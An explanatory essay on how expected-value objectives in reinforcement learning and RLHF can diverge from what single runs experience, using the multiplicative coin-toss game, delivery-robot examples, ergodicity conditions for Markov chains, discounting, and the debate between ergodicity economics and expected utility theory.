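# Ensemble averages versus individual trajectories in AI objective design

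## The average over many runs and the course of one run

Developers usually train AI systems to maximise an average. They may average over the ways a task could unfold, the answers a chatbot could give to one question, or the people whose opinions went into its training. The average can rise while most outcomes get worse, or while a small share of them becomes very bad. Anyone choosing an objective therefore needs to know what it averages over, and whether any single user or machine will ever experience that average.

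### Rewards, policies and the expected return

The usual setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program that acts) learns by trial and error. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces it with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The *state* is the room's current temperature, and the *action* is to switch the heater on or off. At each step the thermostat receives a *reward*, here 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule for picking an action in each state, which may involve chance. A *run*, or trajectory, is one sequence of states, actions and rewards, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards.

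The same policy will earn different returns on different days, because someone opens a window or the policy itself rolls dice. To compare two policies, a designer has to boil each spread of returns down to one number, and the standard choice is the mean:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big]=\sum_{\tau} p_{\pi}(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, $\tau$ is a possible run, $R(\tau)$ is its return, and $p_\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy and environment produce that run. Many systems also use a discount factor between 0 and 1 to make later rewards count less, but the objective is still a mean over runs.

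This mean is the *expectation* or *ensemble average*. It can be pictured as the average across infinitely many copies of the agent, all started at the same moment and each with its own luck. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) observe in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* that the standard textbooks define the goal in terms of this average, and that the definition is intuitively appealing because, if rewards measure how good an action was, an agent should pick the actions with the highest expected reward.

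### When the reward comes from people

Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so developers of language models ask people to compare answers and then fit a reward to their choices. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert describes its basic version in three steps.

1. Developers take a model that can only continue text and train it on examples of questions with good answers, until it responds to instructions.
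2. They collect comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. To these comparisons they fit a *reward model*, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score.
3. They let the language model answer many prompts, score the answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

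The second step needs a link between scores and choices. The Bradley-Terry model supplies it. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fitting the reward model means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimising the average of $-\log P$ over all the comparisons.

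The third step then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the model that entered this step, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strict it is. The first term is an expectation again, this time over prompts and over the responses the model might draw. The run has become very short, though. Lambert points out that in standard RLHF one prompt and one response make up a complete episode, and the response has no influence on which prompt comes next. Longer conversations and chains of actions need a model with many steps, and there the course of a run over time comes back in. (RLHF is by now only one stage of several. Developers add, among other things, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.)

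### The coin-toss game

A simple gamble from *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) shows how much an expectation can differ from what happens in a single run. A player tosses a fair coin repeatedly, staking all their wealth on every toss. Heads multiplies that wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. In other versions, the player may bet only a fraction of their wealth.

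The average factor per round is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. Since the tosses are independent, the mean factors multiply, and mean wealth after $T$ rounds is $1.05^T$ times the stake. An agent with the standard objective of maximising expected wealth should therefore never stop playing.

*The infamous coin toss*, a short introduction to the game by Peters, follows one player who starts with 100. Heads raises this to 150, and tails then lowers it to 90. The reverse order also ends at 90, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Over a long run, heads and tails turn up about equally often, so the player loses about 10% with each pair of rounds. The factor per round is the square root of 0.9, about 0.949, which is a loss of roughly 5%.

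Both calculations are right, and two rounds are enough to show how they can both be true. The four equally likely sequences leave the player with 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36 times the stake. The mean is 1.1025, or 1.05 squared, but three of the four sequences lose money.

For longer games, Clark University's *Random multiplicative processes* gives general formulas for the mean and the most probable value of the product after $N$ rounds. If each round multiplies by $x_1$ with probability $p$ or by $x_2$ with probability $q$, the mean is $(p x_1+q x_2)^N$ and the most probable value is $(x_1^p x_2^q)^N$. With an even number of fair tosses, the most probable value is also the median, the result of the middle-ranked player.

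| Rounds | Mean wealth (stake = 1) | Median wealth | Share of players ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 25% |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.59 | 38% |
| 100 | 131 | 0.005 | 14% |
| 1,000 | about 10²¹ | about 10⁻²³ | 0.01% |

The share of players who are ahead goes to zero in the long run, but it does not fall steadily. After three rounds it is one half, because two heads and a tail leave a player with 1.35 times the starting amount.

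In the row for 100 rounds, the median player throws 50 heads and 50 tails and ends with 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, times the stake. A player needs at least 56 heads to finish ahead, since 55 leave about half the stake and 56 leave about 1.26 times the stake. The probability of getting 56 or more heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is about 14%.

Swapping one tail for a head multiplies a player's final wealth by 2.5. As the number of heads rises, players become scarcer, but up to around 72 heads their wealth grows faster than their numbers fall. Only about one player in 250,000 throws exactly 72 heads, but each of them ends with some 2.9 million times the stake, so this group supplies nearly 9% of the mean. Players with 65 heads or more are fewer than one in 500, yet together they hold over nine-tenths of all the wealth. The mean of 131 therefore mostly reflects their wealth and is a very poor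 guide to what the other players have.

In a simulation to estimate the mean, a small sample of runs will probably include none of the very rich ones, so its average will be far too low. A larger sample may include a few, which raises the average sharply. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) simulated ten players for 1,000 rounds. All ten finished with almost nothing, while the theoretical mean rose beyond the top of the chart. Each player had only about a one in 7,000 chance of being ahead, so this result was expected.

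The gap does not depend on the numbers in this game either. It also appears in *geometric Brownian motion*, a standard model of stock prices in which a quantity grows by random percentages in continuous time. *The sum of log-normal variates in geometric Brownian motion* (2018) gives the mean as $e^{\mu t}$ and the median as $e^{(\mu-\sigma^2/2)t}$, where $\mu$ is the drift and $\sigma$ the size of the fluctuations. The median's growth rate is lower by half the variance, so fluctuations slow a typical run even when they don't change the mean. The coin toss nearly fits this formula. Its logarithmic growth has a variance of about 0.21 per round, which predicts a gap of about 0.105 between the two growth rates. The actual gap is 0.101.

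### Ergodicity and the two limits

The mathematical name for the case in which the two views agree is *ergodicity*. Take some quantity $x$ and write $x_t^{(i)}$ for its value at time $t$ in run $i$. There are two ways to average it:

$$\text{ensemble average at time } t:\quad \lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_t^{(i)}$$

$$\text{time average of run } i:\quad \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_t^{(i)}$$

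The ensemble average is taken across more and more runs at a fixed moment, and the time average is taken over a longer and longer stretch of one run. If the two agree with probability one, the quantity is ergodic, and its expectation is a reliable guide to what a single agent will meet over a long life. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, objects that economists assume this agreement without checking it, and that the expectation of a person's wealth averages over copies of that person they have no access to. He builds a theory of economic choice on this objection. Matthew Ford and John Kay dispute the theory and *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (2023) defends it, but the arithmetic of the coin toss holds whether or not the theory is right.

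The average across players depends on which limit is taken first. If the number of players is fixed, however large, and the number of rounds grows, every player's wealth tends to zero, and so does the average. If the number of rounds $T$ is fixed and the number of players grows, the average settles on $1.05^T$, because there are enough lucky runs to keep it up. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) uses the fact that the two limits do not commute as the sign of a non-ergodic system.

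Papers on this subject often conflate two quantities. The first is the time average of the rewards. If the reward in each round is the change in wealth, the rewards over a run add up to final wealth minus the stake, which is never less than minus one stake. Divided by the number of rounds, this sum tends to zero as the run gets longer. The expected reward is 5% of mean wealth, which keeps growing, so the rewards are not ergodic. But a time average of zero is a weak warning, because a player who refuses every bet also has a time average of zero, so this measure cannot distinguish going broke from not playing.

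The other quantity is the *time-average growth rate*, the long-run rate at which a single run multiplies its wealth:

$$g=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0}=\tfrac12\ln 1.5+\tfrac12\ln 0.6\approx-0.053$$

$W_0$ is the stake and $W_T$ is the wealth after $T$ rounds. This growth rate does distinguish the two players, since the one who sits out has a rate of exactly zero. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) notes that any individual gambler realises the rate of about −5% per round with a probability that approaches one as time passes. Taking the logarithm turns multiplication into addition. The changes in log wealth are independent draws from the same distribution in every round, so their long-run time average equals their expectation. This makes the change in log wealth ergodic, although wealth itself is not.

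Peters and Gell-Mann make the same point with a contrasting version of the gamble, in which each head adds 0.5 of the original stake and each tail takes away 0.4, whatever the player currently owns. The ordinary change in wealth is ergodic in this version, and a single run gains about 0.05 of the stake per round, in line with the expectation. If debts are allowed, about 86% of players are ahead after 100 rounds, compared with 14% in the earlier version. The coin and the first-round payoffs are the same in both versions, but here later gains and losses don't scale with what the player has left.

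Some of the literature uses these terms loosely. Baumann and colleagues (2023) correctly give the time average of the coin-toss rewards as zero. They then warn of a "negative long-term growth rate", which is true of the logarithmic growth rate but not of the average they had just defined. *The infamous coin toss* describes wealth "averaged in one system over a long time" as shrinking by about 5% a round. Wealth itself shrinks at that rate, but its running average falls much more slowly, roughly in proportion to one over the number of rounds. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) calls the ensemble average "ergodic" and the individual trajectory non-ergodic, which cannot be right because ergodicity is agreement between the ensemble average and the time average, not a property of either alone.

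### Averages over time, over outputs and over people

The coin toss concerns what happens over time. A run that loses early has less to bet later, and the ensemble average obscures this by including luckier runs. Strictly, ergodicity concerns only this kind of average. The objectives used for language models contain two other kinds, and people who worry about averages in AI sometimes use the word "ergodic" for those too. The three are related more loosely, in that each mean can be good even when part of what it averages is bad.

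The third step of RLHF averages reward over sampled outputs. Suppose a chatbot's answers are worth 1 with probability 0.99 and −15 with probability 0.01. Its mean reward is 0.84, so the standard objective ranks it above a model that scores 0.8 every time. Rewards don't compound, because each prompt starts afresh. A user who asks a thousand questions will get about 0.84 per question, if a bad answer is a nuisance that only subtracts from the total. The mean misleads someone who asks once, about something important. It also misleads if a single bad answer does damage the user cannot undo, but in that case the damage carries over into the rest of the user's life, so the problem is again about what happens over time.

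The average over people enters earlier, when developers fit the reward model. Lambert describes the comparisons as coming from many labelers, but the usual mathematics, as set out in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), assumes a single underlying reward function, that of "the expert annotator". Pooling the labels is sensible if everybody wants roughly the same thing and the labels differ only through carelessness, because the errors cancel. But suppose 70% of people firmly prefer answer A and 30% just as firmly prefer B. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled labels scores A higher than B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. It would give the same result if every person wavered and chose A seven times in ten. Training then pushes the chatbot towards A for everyone.

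Using the chatbot more does not help the 30% who want B, because they get A every time. By contrast, when answers vary in quality, someone who draws many of them may at least see the good and bad ones even out. By then the reward also no longer reflects the disagreement, so a developer who looks only at reward scores will not find it. Taking logarithms corrects the misleading average in the coin toss, but it would not recover the lost disagreement.

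## Checking whether one run will resemble the average

A developer who knows how a task works can often tell before training whether a single run will settle near the ensemble average. The check has five steps.

1. Fix the policy, and write down everything on which the next step depends. This is the state.
2. Make sure that each reward depends only on the current move from one state to the next, and not on how much the agent has already earned.
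3. Make sure that there are finitely many states and that the chances of moving between them don't change over time.
4. Follow the policy's possible moves from the start, and look for groups of states that a run can enter but never leave. There should be exactly one.
5. Work out what the agent earns in that group. Then add up the expected rewards over the whole period of use, and see whether the policy still looks good.

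The last step matters because the ensemble average and the time average can agree on a disaster.

### When a run forgets where it started

Once the policy is fixed, the states form a *Markov chain*, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. For example, suppose a machine earns 10 points per step while it works and nothing while it is broken. A working machine breaks down with probability 0.1 per step, and a broken one is repaired with probability 0.4. In the long run the machine works 80% of the time, because at that share breakdowns (0.8 × 0.1) balance repairs (0.2 × 0.4). The long-run shares of time spent in each state are the chain's *stationary distribution*. The machine's time average is therefore 8 points per step.

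This chain is *irreducible*, which means that a run can get from any state to any other. It is also *aperiodic*, which means that its visits to a state follow no fixed rhythm. A machine that strictly alternated between working and broken would be periodic. If all copies of it started out working, the ensemble average would alternate between 10 and 0 forever, while each run would average 5 over time. Aperiodicity is a mild condition, because an irreducible chain meets it if a run can stay in even one of its states for another step.

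The *unichain* condition is weaker than irreducibility. A unichain process has one *recurrent class*, a group of states that a run eventually enters, never leaves, and keeps revisiting. It may also have *transient* states, such as a set-up phase, which a run eventually leaves for good.

Baumann and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems about such chains. Both assume finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities, and rewards that depend only on the action and the move.

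The first theorem concerns a chain that is irreducible and aperiodic and whose starting state is drawn at random from the stationary distribution. Its rewards are ergodic in the strict sense: at every single step, the ensemble average equals the time average of almost any run. With such a start, the share of runs in each state never changes, so the expected reward is the same at every step:

$$\rho=\sum_{s,s'}\pi(s)\,P(s,s')\,g(s,s')$$

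Here $\pi(s)$ is the stationary share of state $s$, $P(s,s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$, and $g(s,s')$ is the reward for that move. By a version of the law of large numbers, a single long run visits each state $s$ in proportion to $\pi(s)$, so its time average is also $\rho$.

Real machines usually start in one particular state. If every copy of the machine above starts in the working state, the expected reward after $t$ steps is 8 + 2 × 0.5ᵗ, which gives 10, 9, 8.5 and so on. It never equals 8, but the difference soon becomes negligible. The second theorem covers this case. If the chain is unichain and aperiodic, the rewards are *asymptotically ergodic*, meaning that the ensemble average approaches the time average over time. Wherever a run starts, it ends up in the one recurrent class. The share of copies in each state then approaches its stationary value at a geometric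 rate, and the early rewards don't affect an infinitely long average.

### Finding the groups of states with no way out

For one fixed policy, the fourth step is to draw a graph with an arrow for each move that has a positive probability, then find the groups of states that can all reach one another and that no arrow leaves. *Multidimensional beyond worst-case and almost-sure problems for mean-payoff objectives* (2015) notes that if there is exactly one such group, the long-run average of a run equals its expected value with probability one.

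Checking every policy that an agent might learn is much harder. *Optimal Nudging* (2015) cites a proof by Tsitsiklis that deciding whether all policies are unichain is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. For tasks without chance, *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) gives the test that any two loops in the graph must share a state. This condition is demanding because a task fails if the agent could circle forever in either of two separate loops.

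Many tasks that fail this test still let an agent correct its mistakes. Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, call a task *weakly communicating* if some policy leads from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves behind. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a task with states, actions and rewards, but no fixed policy.) A closely related condition, weak accessibility, can be checked in polynomial time, according to *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021). Weak accessibility ensures that the best achievable long-run average is the same from every start, but not that the developer's policy is unichain.

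Yu and Heidt (2026) argue in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* that practically any real system with irrevocable decisions falls outside this easier class. Their examples are a robot that goes down a slope too steep to climb back up, and one that takes a risky route and damages its parts. Trial and error is of little use in such systems. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to permanent high reward and another to permanent low reward, and the agent cannot tell which is which before trying one.

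### How ergodicity breaks

*Absorbing states* are the clearest case. Baumann and colleagues (2023) use the example of Russian roulette. If many people play one round each, one in six dies on average, but one person who keeps playing is certain to die eventually. The game fails the strict form of ergodicity but meets the asymptotic form, because death is the only recurrent class and the ensemble and time averages both end at zero. A developer who stopped after the fourth step would therefore conclude that the game passes the check.

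A one-time risk can also make the asymptotic form fail. Suppose a robot has to cross a crowd once, with a 1% risk of destruction, and if it survives, it earns 80 points per trip forever. Its expected long-run average is 79.2 points per trip, but no robot averages that, because 99% of them average 80 and the rest average zero. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the general rule that a run's average reward converges to the mean reward of whichever recurrent class the run enters.

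*Rewards that depend on past rewards* break ergodicity even when the states are ergodic. Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models*, describe a plant population that grows by 30% in a good year and shrinks by 25% in a bad one, with both kinds of year equally likely. The weather is an irreducible, aperiodic chain. The mean population grows by 2.5% a year, yet the plants die out, because a good and a bad year together multiply their number by 1.3 × 0.75 = 0.975. Making the population part of the state lets the reward depend only on the current move, but the chain then has infinitely many states and no stationary distribution, so the theorems still don't apply.

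An ergodic decision process does not guarantee ergodic rewards, and rewards can be ergodic even when the process is not. Baumann and colleagues (2023) give the example of an agent that never leaves its initial state and receives +1 at every step. The process is not ergodic because the agent's state always depends on where it started, but the average reward per step is 1 both over time in a single run and across many runs.

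The same paper gives another example that is incorrect. A run moves at random between two states with rewards of +1 and −1, and the paper argues that these rewards are not ergodic because the variance of their sum grows without bound. The sum does spread out, typically to about 100 in either direction after 10,000 steps, but dividing it by the number of steps gives only about 0.01, and this average keeps shrinking as the run continues. The rewards are ergodic, as the first of the 2026 theorems implies. The example is still a useful warning that runs with nearly the same average can have visibly different totals.

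*Disconnected environments* are the next case on the list in Baumann and colleagues (2026), who imagine a delivery robot that its owner may send to either a small town or a big city. Suppose plan A earns 100 points per trip in the town and nothing in the city, plan B does the reverse, and plan C earns 60 in both. If town and city are equally likely, plan C has the highest mean, though it is the best plan in neither place. This mismatch arises only when the policy cannot tell the two environments apart. If the robot can tell where it is, a policy can follow A in the town and B in the city, and maximising the expected score will find that policy.

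*Drifting environments* violate the third step. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) describes an experiment in which an agent chooses between a red and a blue state whose rewards change after 40,000 steps and again after 80,000. The red state's average reward is −0.7 at first, then −1.5, then −0.5. A developer who averaged the red state's rewards during the first stage would get a result close to −0.7, however many runs they used, and could not predict the next stage from it. Every run goes through the same change, so the problem is not that some runs are luckier than others.

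*Other agents* can produce such a drift in an otherwise stable world. A quick delivery route slows down once competing robots have learned to use it, so the same policy earns less. Agents can also trap one another. *Peer influence breaks ergodicity in an opinion dynamics model with external information* (2025) reports simulations of 500 agents that switch between two opinions. Under weak pressure to conform, each agent holds one of the opinions about 60% of the time, and about 60% of the agents hold that opinion at any moment. Above a certain pressure, agents get stuck in one opinion for the rest of the simulation, and time averages vary widely from agent to agent.

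### The delivery robot and the coin toss

The best-known example in Baumann and colleagues (2026) is a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps and avoids the crowd. A successful direct trip earns 90 points, so the direct route averages 0.99 × 90, or about 89 points per trip, which is higher than the safe route's 80.

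But the figure of 89 assumes that the robot is in working order at the start of the trip. The probability that it completes its $k$-th direct trip is $0.99^k$, and its expected total over $n$ trips is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}90\times 0.99^k=8{,}910\,(1-0.99^n)$$

| Trips | Direct route, expected total | Safe route, total | Direct-route robots still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 80 | 99% |
| 10 | 852 | 800 | 90% |
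| 22 | 1,767 | 1,760 | 80% |
| 23 | 1,839 | 1,840 | 79% |
| 100 | 5,649 | 8,000 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 8,910 | 80,000 | 0.004% |

If both robots make the same number of trips, the safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip on. The direct route can never earn more than 8,910 points on average, because the robot completes an average of 99 deliveries before it is destroyed. Direct trips take half as long, so if both robots instead work for the same length of time, the direct route stays ahead for about 1,900 steps, or 190 direct trips against 95 safe ones, and then falls behind permanently.

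Baumann and colleagues use the robot to illustrate what goes wrong with expected values in non-ergodic settings, but the problem comes from averaging per trip. The standard objective is the expected total reward over a whole run, and it favors the safe route if the run is long enough. For some run lengths, it does so even though the typical robot would earn more on the direct route. After 23 trips, 79% of the robots on the direct route are still working and have 2,070 points each, compared with 1,840 on the safe route. The median robot on the direct route stays ahead until the 77th trip. The expected total for the direct route falls behind much earlier because it includes the robots that have stopped working.

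Extending the horizon does not solve the problem in the coin toss. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, so a designer who sums expected rewards over the player's whole life will recommend the bet even more strongly than one who looks at a single round.

The two cases differ in how fast the winnings of lucky runs grow compared with how fast those runs become rare. A surviving robot earns a steady 90 points per trip while its chance of survival falls by 1% per trip, and the geometric decline eventually outweighs the steady growth. In the coin toss, the winnings also grow geometrically, and fast enough to outweigh the rarity of the winners. The robot's problem becomes like the coin toss with one small change, if every delivery raises the reward for the next direct trip by 2% while the safe route stays at 80 points. The expected reward then changes by a factor of 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098 from one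 trip to the next, so it keeps rising. The direct route now has the higher expected total at every horizon, although the crowd eventually destroys every robot that takes it. If the reward grew by less than about 1.01% per trip, the safe route would eventually have the higher expected total.

A developer who finds a fatal state in a task should first try maximizing expected value over the whole period of use. This often solves the problem. There is a case for a different objective when the policy with the highest lifetime expected value still ruins nearly every run, which can happen when gains compound.

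### Average reward and discounting

Since the trouble seems to come from averaging over runs, *average-reward reinforcement learning* looks like a natural remedy. It scores a policy by its long-run reward per step, known as the *gain*:

$$g_\pi(s)=\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac1N\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}r_t\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

The average-reward formula works for the delivery robot, because the direct route has a gain of zero and the safe route has a positive gain. But the formula takes an expectation before taking the limit over time. This order can change the result when rewards compound, although it makes no difference in a finite chain with bounded rewards. In the plant example of Baier and colleagues, the limit of the expected population is infinite, while the expectation of the limit is zero. In the coin toss, staking everything comes out best under the formula because the expectation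 is taken first, as both papers by Baumann and colleagues point out. Reversing the order would not help, because the time average of the rewards is the same for betting and not betting.

An expectation over several recurrent classes is still a mixture too. The robot that crosses the crowd once has a gain of 79.2 per trip, whichever order one uses.

Most systems instead use a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, explain how to read γ as the probability that the run continues for another step, so a factor of 0.99 means a constant 1% chance of ending. The equivalence also holds in reverse, so the direct route's expected total equals what an indestructible robot would earn if the designer discounted each 90-point delivery by 0.99 per trip.

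A discount factor applies the same chance of ending to every policy, so it cannot represent a danger that only some policies face, and it can even hide that danger. If the designer discounts by γ per trip, the direct route is worth 89.1/(1 − 0.99γ) and the safe route 80/(1 − γ), so the direct route is worth more whenever γ is below about 0.92. A robot trained with such a factor would go through the crowd, because its objective gives too little weight to the future trips it could lose. In the coin toss, no discount factor above zero changes the recommendation, because every round has a positive expected reward that grows with the stake.

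The constant-hazard reading also assumes that the designer knows the hazard. Fedus and colleagues discuss Sozou's result that if each run draws its own hazard from an exponential distribution with mean $k$, the average chance of surviving to time $t$ is $1/(1+kt)$. With a mean of 1% per step, 50% of runs survive 100 steps and 9% survive 1,000. With a known hazard of 1%, those figures would be 37% and 0.005%. The late survivors are mostly runs whose environment was safe from the start, much like the robots that happened to go to the town. This *hyperbolic* discounting is therefore an average over environments that may be very different from the one a given robot is in.

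*Microfoundations of Discounting* (2019) instead derives discounting from the assumption that a decision maker maximises the growth rate of wealth. Nobody has yet worked out what this implies for the discount factor in reinforcement learning, and Baumann and colleagues (2026) list it as an open question.

### Measuring how non-ergodic a task is

The same list includes a principled measure of how far a task departs from ergodicity. One candidate from physics is the *ergodicity-breaking parameter*. To compute it, one divides each run's time average by the mean of these averages over all runs, then takes the variance of the results, as *Ergodic properties of occupation times in heterogeneous media* (2025) describes. For an ergodic quantity with a non-zero mean, the parameter goes to zero as the runs get longer, but it is positive in runs of finite length even for ergodic processes. *Genuine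 and spurious (non-)ergodicity in single particle tracking* (2026) gives its size for ordinary Brownian motion, where it shrinks in proportion to one over the measurement time. A developer would therefore have to check how the parameter changes with the length of the runs, because a single value is not very informative.

The parameter has worse problems as a guide to objectives. For the robot that crosses the crowd once, it settles at about 0.01, which looks harmless even though one robot in a hundred loses everything. For the coin toss, it reaches about 20 million after 100 rounds, but like the mean, it depends on extremely rare winners, so an estimate from a few thousand simulated runs would probably be far too low.

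*Spectral Portfolio Theory* (2026) proposes an "ergodicity gap" for wealth, the growth rate of the ensemble mean minus the time-average growth rate. For the coin toss, this is the difference between mean and median growth, about 0.10 per round. It is easy to estimate because logarithmic growth has no such extreme winners. But the gap makes sense only for quantities that multiply and stay above zero. A robot's points add up rather than multiply, and a wrecked robot has no growth rate, so the gap cannot rank the tasks on which developers usually test reinforcement learning.

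## Deciding whether the expectation should be replaced

A longer horizon fixed the delivery robot's objective, but no horizon helps a player who stakes everything on the coin toss. A designer who dislikes that result can keep the expectation but apply it to something other than money, or drop it and score a policy by how fast a single run grows. Economists and physicists disagree about which is right. Both options lead to the same formula in the coin toss, so the disagreement matters most in more complicated situations.

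### Two routes to the logarithm

The argument goes back to a game that Nicolaus Bernoulli described in 1713. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 1 ducat if that happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third and so on. Every possible length of the game adds half a ducat to the expected winnings, so the expectation is infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay more than a few ducats to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli suggested that people care about how useful money is to them, its *utility*, and that utility rises with the logarithm of wealth. Each doubling of wealth then adds the same amount of utility, and someone who owns 100 ducats should pay at most about 4.4 for a ticket. (This figure uses Laplace's later version of the formula. Peters (2011) shows that Bernoulli himself subtracted the price of the ticket in a slightly different way.)

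*Expected utility theory* generalises this idea. Each person has a utility function $U$ and picks the option with the highest $\sum_j p_j U(x_j)$, where $p_j$ is the probability of ending up with wealth $x_j$. A person whose $U$ is a straight line cares only about expected money, while one whose $U$ flattens out as wealth rises avoids risk. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule from axioms about consistent choice.

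In 1956, John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs, arrived at a logarithmic rule for betting without appealing to utility, which he thought was "too general to shed any light on the specific problems" he was working on (Peters, 2011). A gambler who reinvests their winnings makes their money grow fastest in the long run by choosing the bet with the highest expected logarithm of wealth. In 1961, the mathematician Leo Breiman proved that, under fairly general conditions, the wealth of a gambler who follows this rule will almost surely outgrow that of anyone with an essentially different strategy, if both play for long enough.

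### Growth as the definition of rationality

Peters and Gell-Mann turn Kelly's rule into a general theory, known as *ergodicity economics*. They propose defining a rational person as someone who maximises the time-average growth of their wealth. To evaluate a gamble, one must then specify its *dynamics*, meaning how the results of successive gambles combine. The same person should accept the additive version of the coin toss and refuse the multiplicative one. Expected utility theorists would normally attribute caution to the person's character, but here it comes from the circumstances.

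Ole Peters and Alexander Adamou make the rule precise in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*. A person should prefer one way of investing to another if, after a long enough wait, the probability that it leaves them richer comes as close to one as they like. To turn this into a number, suppose that wealth $x$ changes according to

$$dx=a(x)\,dt+b(x)\,dB$$

Here $a(x)$ is the drift, $b(x)$ is the size of the fluctuations and $dB$ is random noise. The next step is to find a function $v(x)$, the *ergodicity transformation*, whose changes have the same distribution at every level of wealth. The long-run average of these changes equals their expectation, so the option with the highest expected change in $v$ also grows fastest over time. The function must satisfy $v'(x)=\beta/b(x)$ for some constant $\beta$, which makes it steeper where the fluctuations are smaller.

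If the fluctuations have a fixed size, $v$ is a straight line. If they are proportional to wealth, $v$ is the logarithm. If they are proportional to the square root of wealth, $v=\sqrt{x}$, which Gabriel Cramer proposed as a utility function in 1728. If they shrink as wealth grows, $v$ curves upwards, and an economist would call someone who maximises growth a risk-seeker.

A person whose utility function equals $v$ will make the same choices under either theory. But a suitable $v$ exists only if the drift and the fluctuations fit together:

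$$a(x)=b(x)\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}+\frac{b'(x)}{2}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is another constant. This is quite restrictive. For someone whose savings are all in shares, $a$ and $b$ are both proportional to wealth, and the logarithm works. A fixed salary adds a constant to $a$ but nothing to $b$, and then no function satisfies the condition exactly.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the mathematics of long-run growth but denied that it determines how everyone should bet. He argued that someone whose utility is not logarithmic may prefer a different strategy, however long they intend to play. Toda (2023) uses an investment problem to show why in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*.

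An investor puts a fraction $\theta$ of their wealth in a risky fund and the rest in a safe account, keeps this fraction constant, and cares only about their wealth at a final date $T$. The fund has an expected return $\mu$ and volatility $\sigma$, and the account pays $r$. The investor's utility is $x^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ measures risk aversion. A value of 0 means a straight line, 1 means the logarithm, and higher values mean more caution. The best fractions are

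$$\theta_{\text{growth}}=\frac{\mu-r}{\sigma^2},\qquad \theta_{\text{utility}}=\frac{\mu-r}{\gamma\,\sigma^2}$$

Neither formula includes the final date, so the two strategies don't move closer together as the horizon gets longer. Suppose the fund returns 7% with a volatility of 20% and the account pays 2%. The growth-optimal investor borrows to hold 125% of their wealth in the fund, while an investor with $\gamma=2$ holds 62.5%.

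The growth-optimal investor will almost surely be richer in the end, but the probability that they are ahead is only 58% after ten years and 73% after a hundred, and it takes about 690 years to reach 95%. At every horizon, the cautious investor considers the 125% portfolio no better than leaving everything in the safe account. The runs in which borrowing ends badly become rarer over time, but their losses become deeper, and with $\gamma=2$ those losses count for enough to cancel the gains. These few very poor runs keep the expected utility down, much as a few very rich players kept the mean up in the coin toss.

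Peters and Adamou go too far when they claim that someone who maximises expected utility is certain to lose actual utility over time unless their utility function is the ergodicity transformation. In this example, the cautious investor's wealth and utility both rise in a typical run, with wealth growing by about 4.3% a year, against 5.1% for the growth-optimal investor. Wealth shrinks in the long run only for investors with $\gamma$ below about 0.44, whose utility is much closer to linear.

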